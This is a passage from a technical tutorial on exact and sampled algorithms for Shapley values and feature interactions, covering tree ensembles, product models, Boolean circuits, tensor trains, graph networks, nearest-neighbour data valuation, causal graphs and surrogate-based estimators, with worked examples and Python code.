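For Model B, this puts 10 in each off-diagonal cell. Subtracting each row's total from `phi` gives the main effects, 25 and 20.

The quadrature method loops only over the features on the current path, of which there are at most d, while the time bound for TreeSHAP-IQ depends on the number of sets drawn from all M features. The quadrature method therefore compares best with TreeSHAP-IQ when a model has many more features than any one path.

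For the interventional game, Nadel and Wettenstein give closed forms for pairwise interactions, and Thies and colleagues extend interventional TreeSHAP to interactions of any order. Once FastPD has computed the coalition values, the full decomposition takes almost no extra computation. TreeSHAP-IQ can also handle this game, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, and Muschalik and colleagues recommend the specialised methods.

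### How fast the new methods are

In benchmarks from May 2026, Wettenstein and colleagues computed pairwise values for 100 rows on the same 12 XGBoost models as before. These are some of the times in seconds:

| Model | TreeSHAP, CPU | Quadrature, CPU | GPUTreeShap | Quadrature, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, large | 59.6 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Adult census, large | 32.5 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
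| Forest cover, large | 2.84 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small | 15.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, large | over 600 | 12.9 | 35.2 | 7.2 |

On a CPU, the quadrature method was between 3.80 and 58.11 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 12.86 over the ten models that TreeSHAP finished within 600 seconds. On a GPU, it was faster than GPUTreeShap on eight of 11 models, by up to 6.65 times, but slower on two forest cover models and the small Fashion-MNIST model. On those three, its CPU version was faster than its GPU version, so both are worth timing before a large job.

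XGBoost returns SHAP interaction values with `predict(pred_interactions=True)`, but they take much longer to compute than Shapley values. For the large Adult model, the quadrature method took about 18 times as long per row to compute the pairwise matrix as the Shapley values.

The tests at higher orders compared Python versions of the quadrature method and TreeSHAP-IQ, each explaining a single row. The quadrature method was 19 to 26 times as fast for three-way interactions. On one forest cover model, it was 12 times as fast at order 2 and about 1,200 times as fast at order 6.

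That model has 54 features but at most 18 on any path. At order 6, the formula for TreeSHAP-IQ gives about 2.9 million sets per node, while the quadrature method considers at most 6,188. This difference can't be the only reason for the speedups, because the quadrature method was also 22 times as fast at order 3 on a California housing model whose paths can include all eight features. The method's vector operations probably account for much of that speedup.

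### The number of answers

Faster algorithms don't reduce the number of interactions. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and 3.9 million sets of four. The pairwise matrix for Fashion-MNIST's 784 features has 614,656 cells, and storing it for 1,000 rows and one output takes about 2.5 GB in single precision.

Trees reduce the problem because a set of features has a non-zero interaction only if the features share a path. As Thies and colleagues point out, a tree with L leaves and depth D has at most

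$$L\binom{D}{s}$$

non-zero interactions of order s. A tree with 64 leaves and depth 6 has at most 960 interacting pairs. However, the bound applies to each tree separately, and thousands of trees can cover most of the pairs between them.

Computing the values can also take too long. The quadrature method took 38 seconds to find the three-way interactions for a single row of the large Adult model. On the large California housing model, both methods exceeded the 600-second limit.

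In the interventional game, estimating high-order terms also takes a lot of background data. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which consist of a single high-order interaction. With too few background rows, false lower-order effects appeared. With enough rows, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but they could only detect a seven-way interaction reliably, not measure it precisely.

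### When to ask for interactions

Listing the features that moved a prediction most doesn't require interaction values. They are also unnecessary for a boosted model in which each tree splits on only one feature, because such a model has no interactions under the path-dependent or interventional game.

Plotting a feature's Shapley values against its own values is often a good first check for interactions. A main effect depends only on the feature's own value, so if two people have the same temperature but different Shapley values for temperature, the whole difference comes from interactions. An interaction matrix is therefore worth computing when the plot has a wide vertical spread, but adds little when the points form a thin line.

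Hiabu and colleagues found that in a model predicting bicycle rentals, whether it was a working day had no main effect but interacted strongly with the hour. Working days had more rentals in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. A single average importance for this feature would hide that pattern. Similarly, Muschalik and colleagues found that in a model of California house prices, most of latitude's contribution to one prediction came from its interaction with longitude. The model was using the house's location, which neither coordinate gives on its own.

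The decomposition can also remove a feature from a trained model. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries in which everyone earned one unit per weekly working hour and men earned 20 units extra. Men worked 40 hours on average and women worked 30. The model predicted salaries about 30 units higher for men than for women. Retraining without sex didn't reduce this gap, because the new model could infer sex from hours. Dropping every term that involved sex from the original model's decomposition reduced the gap to 10.6, close to the 10 units that the difference in hours explains. This correction is right only if sex affects hours, not the reverse, and if the gap due to hours is acceptable.

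Pairwise interactions are usually the place to start. Muschalik and colleagues computed interactions up to order 7 for one prediction on the German Credit dataset and found the effects faded at order 5 and almost vanished beyond that. By order 5 there are thousands of terms per prediction, too many to read. Muschalik and colleagues say user studies still need to test whether higher-order explanations help people understand a model.

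## Exact algorithms for models other than trees

Shapley values are easy to compute for a single leaf of a tree because the leaf's game is a product over the few features on its path. Other models have other kinds of structure, and each kind gives a different way to avoid enumerating all 2^M coalitions.

### Sums: linear regression and additive models

In a linear regression, feature i's interventional value is β_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is its background average. The feature makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition, so its Shapley value equals that contribution. The same holds for an additive model, which replaces each β_i x_i with a curve s_i(x_i). The feature's value is then s_i(x_i) minus the average of s_i over the background. After one pass over the background to compute the averages, explaining each prediction takes one subtraction per feature. Correlations between features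 have no effect, because each average involves only one feature.

Correlations start to matter once the regression contains a product of two features. For the term x₁x₂, averaging the two possible orders and then the background rows gives feature 1 the value

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_1x_2 + x_1\mu_2 - \mu_1x_2 - \mu_{12}\right),$$

where μ₁₂ is the background average of the product.

Model B is a regression of this kind, since its output equals 10 × Cough + 80 × Cough × Fever. In the correlated data, each symptom appears in half the rows, and both appear in 40%. For the person with both symptoms, the product term gives each symptom 80 × (1 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.4)/2 = 24, and the Cough term gives Cough another 10 × 0.5 = 5. The totals, 29 for Cough and 24 for Fever, match the interventional values from before, but this calculation uses three averages instead of a comparison with 100 rows. If the symptoms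 were independent, μ₁₂ would be 0.25 and the formula would give 35 and 30.

### Products: counts, odds, hazards and kernels

Some models multiply one factor per feature, as the odds of a logistic regression do. A Poisson regression, which predicts counts, has the same form. Mohammadi and colleagues list the main cases that their algorithm, QuadraSHAP, covers:

| Model | Quantity explained | Factor for feature j | Products in the model |
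|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson and other log-link regressions | expected count, rate or cost | exp(β_j x_j) | 1 |
| Logistic regression | odds | exp(β_j x_j) | 1 |
| Naive Bayes | odds | probability of x_j if "yes", divided by its probability if "no" | 1 |
| Cox survival model | hazard relative to the baseline hazard | exp(β_j x_j) | 1 |
| Product-kernel model | prediction | similarity of x_j to one training row's value | one per training row |

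A kernel model's prediction is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training rows. With the common Gaussian kernel, each similarity is a product of one factor per feature.

Take one product and one background row, and let feature j contribute a_j when present and b_j when missing. Its Shapley value is the integral that the quadrature algorithms use for a leaf:

$$\phi_i = (a_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \prod_{j\neq i}\bigl((1-p)\,b_j + p\,a_j\bigr)\,dp.$$

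The product runs over all M features instead of the few on a tree path, so an exact answer needs M/2 quadrature points.

```python
import numpy as np

def product_shap(a, b, points):
    t, weight = np.polynomial.legendre.leggauss(points)
    t, weight = (t + 1) / 2, weight / 2
    logs = np.log(b + np.outer(t, a - b))     # one row per point
    others = np.exp(logs.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True) - logs)
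    return (a - b) * (weight @ others)
```

In the earlier logistic regression with log-odds −3 + 2 × Cough + 3 × Fever, the factors are e² for Cough and e³ for Fever when the symptoms are present, and 1 when they are missing. One point is enough for two features. Multiplying the function's output by e^−3 for the intercept gives 3.35 for Cough and 3.99 for Fever, which match the odds row of the earlier table.

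The code multiplies all M factors once per point and then divides out each feature's own factor, so k points take time proportional to Mk. It adds logarithms because a product of thousands of numbers can be too large or too small to store. This version assumes positive factors, but QuadraSHAP also tracks signs. If a factor can be zero, QuadraSHAP avoids the division by multiplying the product of the factors before each feature's own by the product of the factors after it. Models with several products or background rows need one such calculation for each pair of a product and a row.

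### An error bound computed in advance

M/2 points are too many for a model with hundreds of thousands of features, so Mohammadi and colleagues let the user set an error tolerance. Their program then computes from the factors how many points guarantee that tolerance.

The error of Gauss-Legendre quadrature depends on how fast the function grows just outside the interval from 0 to 1, including at complex numbers nearby. Here the function is a product of straight lines, each running from b_j to a_j. On an ellipse that extends a distance δ beyond both ends of the interval, such a line can exceed the larger of |a_j| and |b_j| by at most |a_j − b_j|δ. The growth of the whole product therefore depends mainly on one number, the total relative change of the other features' factors:

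$$\Lambda_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{|a_j-b_j|}{\max(|a_j|,|b_j|)}.$$

With k points, the error in φ_i is at most

$$|a_i-b_i|\prod_{j\neq i}\max(|a_j|,|b_j|)\times \min_{\rho>1}\ \frac{32}{15}\,\frac{e^{\Lambda_i(\rho+1/\rho-2)/4}}{(1-\rho^{-2})\,\rho^{2k}}.$$

The factor before the multiplication sign sets the scale, and the rest shrinks quickly as k grows. A larger ρ means a larger ellipse, which helps by increasing ρ^{2k} in the denominator but also makes the exponential larger, so the program looks for the ρ that best balances the two. It then uses the smallest k that meets the tolerance, or M/2 if no smaller k does.

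The number of points grows roughly with the square root of Λ. If a model has 10,000 features and each factor changes by 1% between the background row and the input, Λ is about 100. An exact answer then takes 5,000 points, but 20 points bring the error below a millionth of the scale.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on two Cox models of cancer data, using 30 background patients and explaining five others per model on one graphics processor:

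| Data | Features | Points, exact | Time, exact | Points, tolerance 10^−6 | Time, tolerance 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 54,675 | 27,338 | 4.8 s | 48–57 | 0.06 s |
| DNA methylation in glioma | 396,065 | 198,033 | 311 s | 41–53 | 0.36 s |

The times are per patient and leave out the one-off calculation of the quadrature points. For the larger model, the two sets of values differed by at most 1.75 × 10^−7. The difference was the same at tolerances of 0.1 and 0.001, so it probably comes from rounding rather than from too few points.

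The bound is conservative. In tests with 1,000 features, where an exact result requires 500 points, the median number of points certified as sufficient for a tolerance of 10^−6 ranged from 4 for a kernel regression to 43 for a logistic regression. For every input, 14 would have been enough.

The bound covers only the quadrature error, not rounding or the sampling error from the choice of background. With 30 background patients, the sampling error is probably far larger than a millionth.

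### An earlier method for kernels

Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet published PKeX-Shapley, an exact algorithm for product kernels, before QuadraSHAP appeared. The running time of PKeX-Shapley grows with the square of the number of features. On one processor it took 17.5 seconds per input for 500 features and 79 seconds for 1,000, and it exceeded the 300-second limit at 2,000. QuadraSHAP took 0.06 seconds for 1,000 features and 0.3 seconds for 5,000.

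QuadraSHAP ran with a tolerance of 10^−6 in this comparison, which required only five or six points. An exact result for 1,000 features requires 500 points, which would take about 5 seconds if time grows in proportion to the number of points, so most of the advantage comes from accepting a tiny error.

Both methods used a game in which a missing feature's factor is 1. For a Gaussian kernel, this treats the missing value as equal to every training row's value at once, which no real input can do. The Shapley values then sum to the prediction minus the total of the kernel weights, and this total may not be the model's output for any input. The baseline and interventional games are easier to interpret for comparisons with real people or cases, and QuadraSHAP can compute Shapley values for both.

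### Circuits: one number per coalition size

An earlier section explained why Shapley values are easy to compute for deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits if the features are independent. The algorithm of Arenas and colleagues works from the inputs of the circuit to its output. For each gate and each coalition size s, it stores the gate's expected output summed over all coalitions of size s drawn from the features below the gate.

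If x is the input we are explaining, the rules are:

- **A feature** that is "yes" with probability p has p for size 0, and 1 or 0 for size 1, depending on its value in x.
- **NOT:** subtract each number from the number of coalitions of that size.
- **AND:** multiply the two lists like polynomials, so that size 2 collects 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 2 + 0.
- **OR:** add the two lists. If one input lacks a feature that the other has, first multiply its list by (1, 1) in the same polynomial way, once per missing feature.

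Suppose a clinic refers patients who have a fever and either a cough or a rash. This rule can be written as the circuit Fever AND (Cough OR (NOT Cough AND Rash)). The two inputs of the OR gate can't both be true, and the inputs of each AND gate share no features. The symptoms are independent, and each has probability 1/2. We want to explain the referral of a patient with a fever and a cough but no rash.

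To find Fever's value, fix Fever at "yes", which leaves the OR gate:

| Gate | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 1/2 | 1 | |
| NOT Cough | 1/2 | 0 | |
| Rash | 1/2 | 0 | |
| NOT Cough AND Rash | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cough, multiplied by (1, 1) for Rash | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| OR | 3/4 | 3/2 | 1 |

With Fever fixed at "no", the output is always 0, so the last row is also the difference between the two cases. Weighting it by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 gives 5/6. When Fever joins a coalition, its probability rises from 1/2 to 1, so Fever gets half of this, 5/12. The other two features work the same way:

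| Feature | Difference, size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Weighted sum | Change in probability | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 3/4 | 3/2 | 1 | 5/6 | +1/2 | 5/12 |
| Cough | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 7/12 | +1/2 | 7/24 |
| Rash | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/2 | −1/12 |

The values sum to 5/8. The clinic refers this patient and refers 3/8 of all patients, so the total is right.

If every feature is a fair coin flip, the algorithm can work with whole numbers. In *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2020) use almost the same rules to count, for each l, the accepted inputs that agree with x on exactly l features. For the OR gate above, the counts for l = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 1 and 1. An accepted input that agrees with x on l features contributes to the total for size s once for each way to choose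 s of those l features, so the counts give the size totals in the table.

The time per feature is proportional to the number of wires in the circuit times M². The main reason to use a circuit is that it can be exponentially smaller than any decision tree for the same classifier. Researchers have converted Bayesian classifiers, binary neural networks and random forests into such circuits. The conversion can take a lot of computation and may produce a very large circuit, but it only has to be done once. Features can have more than two values, in which case the circuit's inputs are statements such as "region = north".

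### Chains: models that read one feature at a time

A weighted automaton reads its input one feature at a time and keeps a short list of numbers, its state. Each feature's value selects a matrix that multiplies the state, and a final set of weights turns the last state into the output. A linear regression fits this form with a state of two numbers, a constant 1 and the running total. Decision trees and recurrent networks without nonlinear units also fit this form.

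Reading Model B this way requires a state of two numbers, the probabilities that the person has no cough and that they have one. With independent symptoms, the state after the first step is (1/2, 1/2) if Cough is missing and (0, 1) if it is present. The second step multiplies the cough probability by 50 if Fever is missing and by 90 if Fever is present. The four coalitions give 25, 50, 45 and 90, as before.

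Because every step of a longer chain is a matrix multiplication, we can add up the states of all coalitions of the same size among the features read so far and carry on with the sums. After 50 features there are 51 states to store instead of 2^50. To find one feature's Shapley value, we run the chain with that feature present and again with it missing, and apply the Shapley weights to the differences.

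When the data are correlated, a second chain must generate the missing values. Marzouk and colleagues use a hidden Markov model as this chain and combine it with the model's chain. In the interventional game, the data chain draws a value for every feature, including those in the coalition, and a switch at each step selects either the drawn value or x's own value as the model's input. The combined state has one entry for each pair of a model state and a data state, so the total time is polynomial in the sizes of both chains.

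### What parallel processors can do for chains

A tensor train is a chain of this kind whose matrices can differ from one position to the next. Marzouk and colleagues built one large tensor train that contains the Shapley values of every feature for every possible input. Each position combines four small arrays, one each for the model, the data distribution, the switch, and a counter of the coalition size.

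Evaluating a chain means multiplying a sequence of matrices, and the grouping doesn't affect the result. With enough processors, we can multiply neighbours in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. A chain of 1,000 features then takes 10 rounds instead of 999 steps. Marzouk and colleagues use this to show that computing exact Shapley values is in the class NC², which means that with a polynomial number of processors, the time grows at most with the square of the logarithm of the problem's size. Their result covers tensor trains, decision trees, sums of trees, linear models and linear recurrent networks. The data distribution can be any tensor train, which includes independent features, the rows of a dataset and hidden Markov models.

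This result describes how the running time grows and gives little indication of the time on a real machine. The counter alone has up to M² states, because it has to track which feature gets the credit as well as how many are present. For 100 features, with 10 states each for the model and the data, the matrices would have a million rows. Most entries are zero, but for trees the specialised algorithms in the earlier sections are a much safer choice.

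The construction also yields an algorithm for some neural networks. In a binarized network, a unit outputs +1 if at least c of its inputs agree in sign with its weights, where c depends on the unit's bias. A chain that reads the inputs one at a time can evaluate a layer by keeping one counter per unit. Each counter can stop at c, so a layer of W units has about c^W combinations of counter values. Marzouk and colleagues show that the time to convert the whole network into a tensor train is about c^W multiplied by a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs.

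With 10 units per layer, c^W is about 10 million for a threshold of 5 and about 10^17 for a threshold of 50. For a fixed width, c^W is polynomial in c with exponent W, which explains the earlier result that bounding the width is enough for polynomial time. Bounding both c and W makes c^W a constant, so deeper networks and longer inputs add only polynomial time. Small thresholds are a realistic design choice, since Jia and Rinard limited c during training to make networks easier to verify, but small widths are a much stronger restriction.

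### Few interactions: sparse Fourier representations

Any function of yes/no features is a weighted sum of parity functions. The parity function of a set A of features is +1 if an even number of them are "yes" and −1 if an odd number are. There are 2^M such functions, but many models need only a few of them. For example, Model B is

$$25 - 25\,\chi_{C} - 20\,\chi_{F} + 20\,\chi_{CF},$$

where χ_C, χ_F and χ_CF are the parities of Cough, Fever and both.

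Parity functions have unusually simple Shapley values. Compare an input x with a background row b, and let D be the number of features in A on which they differ. Each of these features flips the sign whenever it joins a coalition, so they are interchangeable and share the total change equally. If D is even, the sign ends where it started and every feature gets zero. If D is odd, each of the D features gets

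$$\frac{2\,\chi_A(x)}{D}$$

times the function's weight.

When the person with both symptoms is compared with someone who has only a cough, Fever is the only feature that differs. It gets 2 × (−20) × (−1) = 40 from its own parity and 2 × 20 × 1 = 40 from the joint parity, and the total of 80 matches the earlier baseline value. When the comparison is with someone who has neither symptom, the joint parity contributes nothing because D is 2, and the Cough and Fever parities give 50 and 40.

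The computation time is proportional to the product of the number of terms, the number of background rows, and the number of features in a term. FourierSHAP (Gorji et al., 2025) builds on this kind of representation and suits models whose representation has few terms. Shallow trees are one example, because a tree of depth D over yes/no features has at most 2^D terms per leaf. For a neural network, the terms usually have to be estimated, and the Shapley values are then exact only for the estimate.

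### Local interactions: graph neural networks

A graph neural network makes a prediction about a network of linked nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule. In each layer, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, so after two layers a node's numbers depend only on nodes at most two links away.

Suppose the players are the nodes, and a missing node keeps its links but takes a fixed baseline value. If the network's output is a sum over nodes, the game is a sum of small games, one per node, each involving only that node's neighbourhood. Because Shapley values are linear, we can compute them for each small game by enumeration and add them up.

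In a two-layer graph neural network applied to a chain of 30 atoms, each atom's neighbourhood has at most five atoms, so exact Shapley values require at most 30 × 2^5 = 960 coalition values instead of about a billion. GraphSHAP-IQ (Muschalik et al., 2025) uses this locality and also computes interactions between nodes from the same coalition values.

The method stops being practical when neighbourhoods get large. A third layer would raise the limit to seven atoms in the chain, but in a social network three links can reach almost everyone. The method also requires a simple final step, because if the network feeds the sum through another nonlinear layer, the output is no longer a sum of local games. A vote of trees is harder than an average for the same reason.

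### Nearest neighbours: valuing training data

The players can be training rows instead of features. Dividing a model's accuracy among the rows shows which ones help it and which harm it. For most models this requires retraining on many subsets of the data. A K-nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training, and Jia and colleagues found in 2019 that its exact Shapley values can be computed with little more than sorting.

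For one test case, let the value of a set of training rows be the number of its K rows nearest to the test case that have the correct label, divided by K. Number all R training rows from nearest to farthest, and let c_i be 1 if row i has the correct label and 0 otherwise.

The farthest row counts only if fewer than K rows arrived before it. In a random order this has probability K/R, so if R is at least K, its value is c_R/R. For the others, compare row i with row i + 1. Exchanging one for the other in a coalition matters only if fewer than K of the i − 1 nearer rows are present. In a random order, the number of nearer rows present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1, which gives

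$$\phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{c_i - c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}.$$

With K = 1 and four rows whose labels, from nearest to farthest, are correct, wrong, correct and wrong, the values in the same order are 5/6, −1/6, 1/3 and 0. They sum to 1, the accuracy on this test case. The full model doesn't use the second row here, but that row has a negative value because it gives the wrong answer whenever the nearest row is missing.

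Sorting takes time proportional to R log R for each test case. Because Shapley values are linear, we can average the results over a whole test set. The values measure how useful each row is to this classifier, and different rows may help a different model.

### Causal graphs: interventions with the same effect

The interventional game changes a model's inputs. The do-Shapley value instead explains an outcome in the world, where v(S) is the expected outcome if someone set the variables in S to their values in x. Computing it requires a causal model, which consists of a graph of which variables cause which and an equation for each variable.

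Many interventions in such a graph are equivalent. Suppose family income affects a student's chance of admission only through hours of tutoring. Once we set the hours of tutoring, also setting income doesn't change the chance of admission. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* groups coalitions with the same effect into classes. Each class has a smallest member, its basis, and a largest, its closure, and contains every coalition between the two. In this example, the empty coalition and {income} each form their own class, and {tutoring} and {income, tutoring} together form a third.

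The algorithm starts with the set of all variables and finds its basis by checking which variables can reach the outcome without passing through another member of the set. Removing any one basis variable from the set gives the closure of another class. Repeating this for each new set, from largest to smallest, finds every class.

Each class then needs one evaluation of v, multiplied by a weight for each variable. If the closure has u more variables than the basis, and the basis has s, the weight for a variable in the basis is

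$$\sum_{t=0}^{u}\binom{u}{t}\,w(s+t-1),$$

where w is the Shapley weight from the first section. For a variable outside the closure, the weight is the same sum with w(s + t) instead, and a minus sign. For a variable in the closure but not the basis, the weight is zero, because the coalitions with and without it cancel.

Suppose the chance of admission is 30% with no intervention, 40% if we set only income, and 60% if we set tutoring, whether or not we also set income. Income's Shapley value is 40/2 − 30/2 = 5 percentage points, and tutoring's is 60 − 40/2 − 30/2 = 25. The two values add up to the rise from 30% to 60%.

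The running time is proportional to the number of classes times the sum of the number of variables, the number of links and the time for one evaluation. A chain of M causes has M + 1 classes, while M separate direct causes have 2^M. On graphs learned from real datasets, there were usually well under 2^M classes.

Data alone may not determine the effect of an intervention, for example if an unmeasured variable influences both the cause and the outcome. The researchers proved that, for a given graph, if the effects of the M interventions on single variables can be determined from the data, so can the effects of all the others. This result assumes the graph is correct, so the values can be wrong if the graph's causal assumptions are wrong.

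### What makes a game easy

These algorithms use two kinds of structure, and some use both:

| Model or game | What the algorithm uses | Time for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | each term has one feature | M, after one pass over the background |
| Product | coalition values multiply | Mk per product and background row, with k at most M/2 |
| Boolean circuit | totals by coalition size | wires × M² per feature |
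| Chain | totals by coalition size | polynomial in the sizes of the model and data chains |
| Sparse Fourier | few terms, interchangeable features | terms × features per term, per background row |
| Graph neural network | small neighbourhoods | nodes × 2^(neighbourhood size) |
| K nearest neighbours | number of nearer rows present | R log R per test case |
| Causal graph | coalitions with equal effects | classes × (variables + links + one evaluation) |

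Some games split into a sum of parts with few features each, so each part can be treated separately. In others, coalitions of the same size can share one total because later steps treat them all alike. Causal graphs fit neither description, but the principle is similar, since whole groups of coalitions can share one evaluation.

A wide neural network with ordinary weights usually has neither kind of structure. Each unit in its first layer mixes all the features, and its nonlinear output depends on which features are present, not just how many.

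## Sampling, and exact computation on a fitted surrogate

Exact computation is hard for ordinary neural networks, so we have to estimate their Shapley values by running the model on a sample of coalitions. The most accurate estimators then fit a tree ensemble to the sampled coalition values and compute the Shapley values of that ensemble exactly.

### Random orders

Permutation sampling is the simplest estimator. It draws a random order of the features, adds them one at a time, records how much each one changes the game's value, and averages these changes over many orders. Each order gives one contribution for every feature and takes M + 1 evaluations of the game.

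In Model B with independent symptoms, Cough's contribution is 25 or 45 points with equal chance, so its standard deviation is 10. The average over r random orders therefore has a standard error of

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{r}}.$$

The standard error is 1 point for 100 sampled orders and 0.1 for 10,000, while four evaluations of the game give the exact answer. Sampling also needs only those four values. Its error comes from drawing one order more often than the other. If Cough comes first in 51% of the orders, for example, the estimate is 34.8 instead of 35.

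Exact recursion is also much faster than sampling for larger tree ensembles. Suppose we want Shapley values for the baseline game on a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10, each with 1,024 leaves. One random order takes 101 model runs, or about a million splits. The exact pairwise algorithm visits each node at most once, for a total of at most about two million visits. It therefore computes the exact values of all 100 features with about as much work as two random orders.

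### Regression on coalitions

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats estimation as a regression problem. It looks for the additive game, with one number per feature, that best matches v. The additive game must equal v for the empty and the full coalition, and an error on any other coalition of size s counts with weight

$$\frac{1}{s\,(M-s)\binom{M}{s}}.$$

Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values. In Model B, the numbers a for Cough and b for Fever must sum to 65, and the regression minimises (25 − a)² + (20 − b)². The main effects, 25 and 20, sum to 45, so the best fit adds half of the missing 20 points to each, giving a = 35 and b = 30.

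Fitting all 2^M coalitions would be as slow as enumeration, so KernelSHAP fits only a sample of them. If the game is additive, a small sample gives the exact values. Otherwise the estimates are slightly biased for any finite sample. Leverage SHAP, by Musco and Witter, improves the choice of coalitions.

*PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression and then divides each term equally among its features. This makes the fit more accurate, but the computation time grows with the square of the number of terms, which is about 167,000 for 100 features and terms up to order 3.

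### Fitting trees to the game

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, replaced the additive game with boosted trees. Their method uses linearity. For any surrogate game f,

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v-f).$$

If f is a tree ensemble, we can compute the first term exactly. We then need sampling only to estimate the second term, which is small if f fits well.

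The simplest version takes a few lines of Python. Here `v` takes a row of M ones and zeros, where 1 means that the feature is present:

```python
import numpy as np, shap, xgboost

def permutation_shap(v, M, orders, rng):
    phi = np.zeros(M)
    for _ in range(orders):
        present = np.zeros(M)
        last = v(present)
        for i in rng.permutation(M):
            present[i] = 1
            new = v(present)
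            phi[i] += new - last
            last = new
    return phi / orders

def corrected_shap(v, M, samples, orders, rng):
    S = (rng.random((samples, M)) < rng.random((samples, 1))).astype(float)
    trees = xgboost.XGBRegressor().fit(S, [v(s) for s in S])
    explainer = shap.TreeExplainer(trees, data=np.zeros((1, M)))
    phi = explainer.shap_values(np.ones((1, M)))[0]
    rest = lambda s: v(s) - trees.predict(s[None])[0]
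    return phi + permutation_shap(rest, M, orders, rng)
```

The trees' inputs indicate which features are present, so the surrogate's game is a baseline game that compares a row of ones with a row of zeros. The `data` argument therefore matters, because without it SHAP would return path-dependent values, which depend on the mix of coalitions in the sample.

Suppose the trees learn Model B's game correctly except that they predict 50 instead of 45 for Fever alone. Their exact Shapley values are 32.5 for each symptom. The leftover game v − f is −5 for Fever alone and 0 for the other coalitions, so Cough adds 0 to it if it comes first and 5 if it comes second. Adding the average, 2.5, to the trees' 32.5 gives Cough's correct value of 35. Cough's contributions have a standard deviation of 2.5 in the leftover game and 10 in the original, so a standard error of 0.1 takes 625 random orders instead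 of 10,000.

### Why the correction removes the bias

Once f is fixed, the average of the sampled correction over all possible samples is exactly φ(v − f). Adding φ(f) gives φ(v), so the estimate is unbiased however poorly f fits v, though a poor fit makes it noisier.

This argument fails if we correct f on the same coalitions that we used to train it. A flexible enough ensemble could fit the training coalitions exactly, and the correction would then be zero however wrong the trees were on other coalitions. The code above avoids this by drawing new orders. Witter and colleagues use cross-fitting, which wastes fewer evaluations. They split the sampled coalitions into ten parts, train on nine, correct on the tenth, and average the results over the ten choices of held-out part.

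They also offer a faster version that trains and corrects on the same sample. It is biased but consistent, meaning that it returns the exact values once the sample contains every coalition. With trees, it ran 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast as the cross-fitted version, but its error was typically 1.8 times as large.

The correction uses a technique called maximum sample reuse. Each sampled value v(S) counts positively for the features in S and negatively for the others, so each evaluation contributes to every feature's estimate. Used alone, this technique is noisy because its variance depends on the magnitude of v(S). Adding 1,000 to a model's output would make the estimates much worse without changing any Shapley value. Subtracting a good surrogate first removes most of this noise.

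Witter and colleagues compared the estimators on eight datasets, allowing 40 evaluations per feature. The error here is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true values:

| Estimator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Additive surrogate with correction | 0.00054 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 |
| Trees with correction | 0.00014 |

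Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 4% of the size of the true values for permutation sampling and about 1% for corrected trees. The trees had the lowest average error on seven of the eight datasets. With very few evaluations, the trees have too little data to learn from and do worse than KernelSHAP.

The comparison somewhat favours the trees, because the model being explained was itself a random forest on datasets with 30 or more features. The researchers chose it because they needed a model with known exact values. On the smaller datasets, they explained neural networks.

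Thies and colleagues used the same two steps for interactions and tested them on 54 datasets. The correction reliably helps for single features, but it gets noisier as the interaction order k and the number of features M grow. They recommend it for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of evaluations is far larger than M^(k−1). When they explained the predictions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the corrected version took about ten times as long and was no more accurate.

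### Words in a prompt

Surrogates suit language models because each evaluation is slow and a prompt can have hundreds of words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats the words, sentences or image patches of one input as the features and replaces missing ones with a mask token. It runs the model on random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs, rewrites the trees as a sum of parity functions and keeps the largest terms. On two tasks, about 200 terms were enough to match the full set. Shapley values and interactions follow from these terms by simple formulas.

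Boosted trees suit this task because the interactions tend to be hierarchical. In tests on sentiment analysis and image captioning, when a group of features had one of the largest interactions, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one feature did too. Trees find such groups easily because they add one split at a time.

The ProxySPEX paper compares its method with the lasso, which gives each feature one number and ignores interactions, and with SPEX, an earlier method by the same researchers that searches for interactions directly. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to reach the same R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the explanation reproduces on new masks. Its R² was around 15% to 25% higher than the lasso's. It still needs many runs, with 16,384 for a 256-word review at the largest budget tested.

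ProxySPEX has no correction step, so its Shapley values are exact for the fitted terms but biased as estimates for the language model. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the trees do badly when the important interactions aren't hierarchical. The reported R² doesn't directly measure the error in the Shapley values, but a low R² is a clear sign that they may be inaccurate.

### Half of the game doesn't matter

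Any game splits into an odd part, which changes sign when we swap a coalition for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. The odd part is (v(S) − v(S̄))/2, where S̄ again contains the features outside S. For Model B:

| Coalition | v(S) | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25 | −32.5 | 57.5 |
| Cough | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Fever | 45 | −2.5 | 47.5 |
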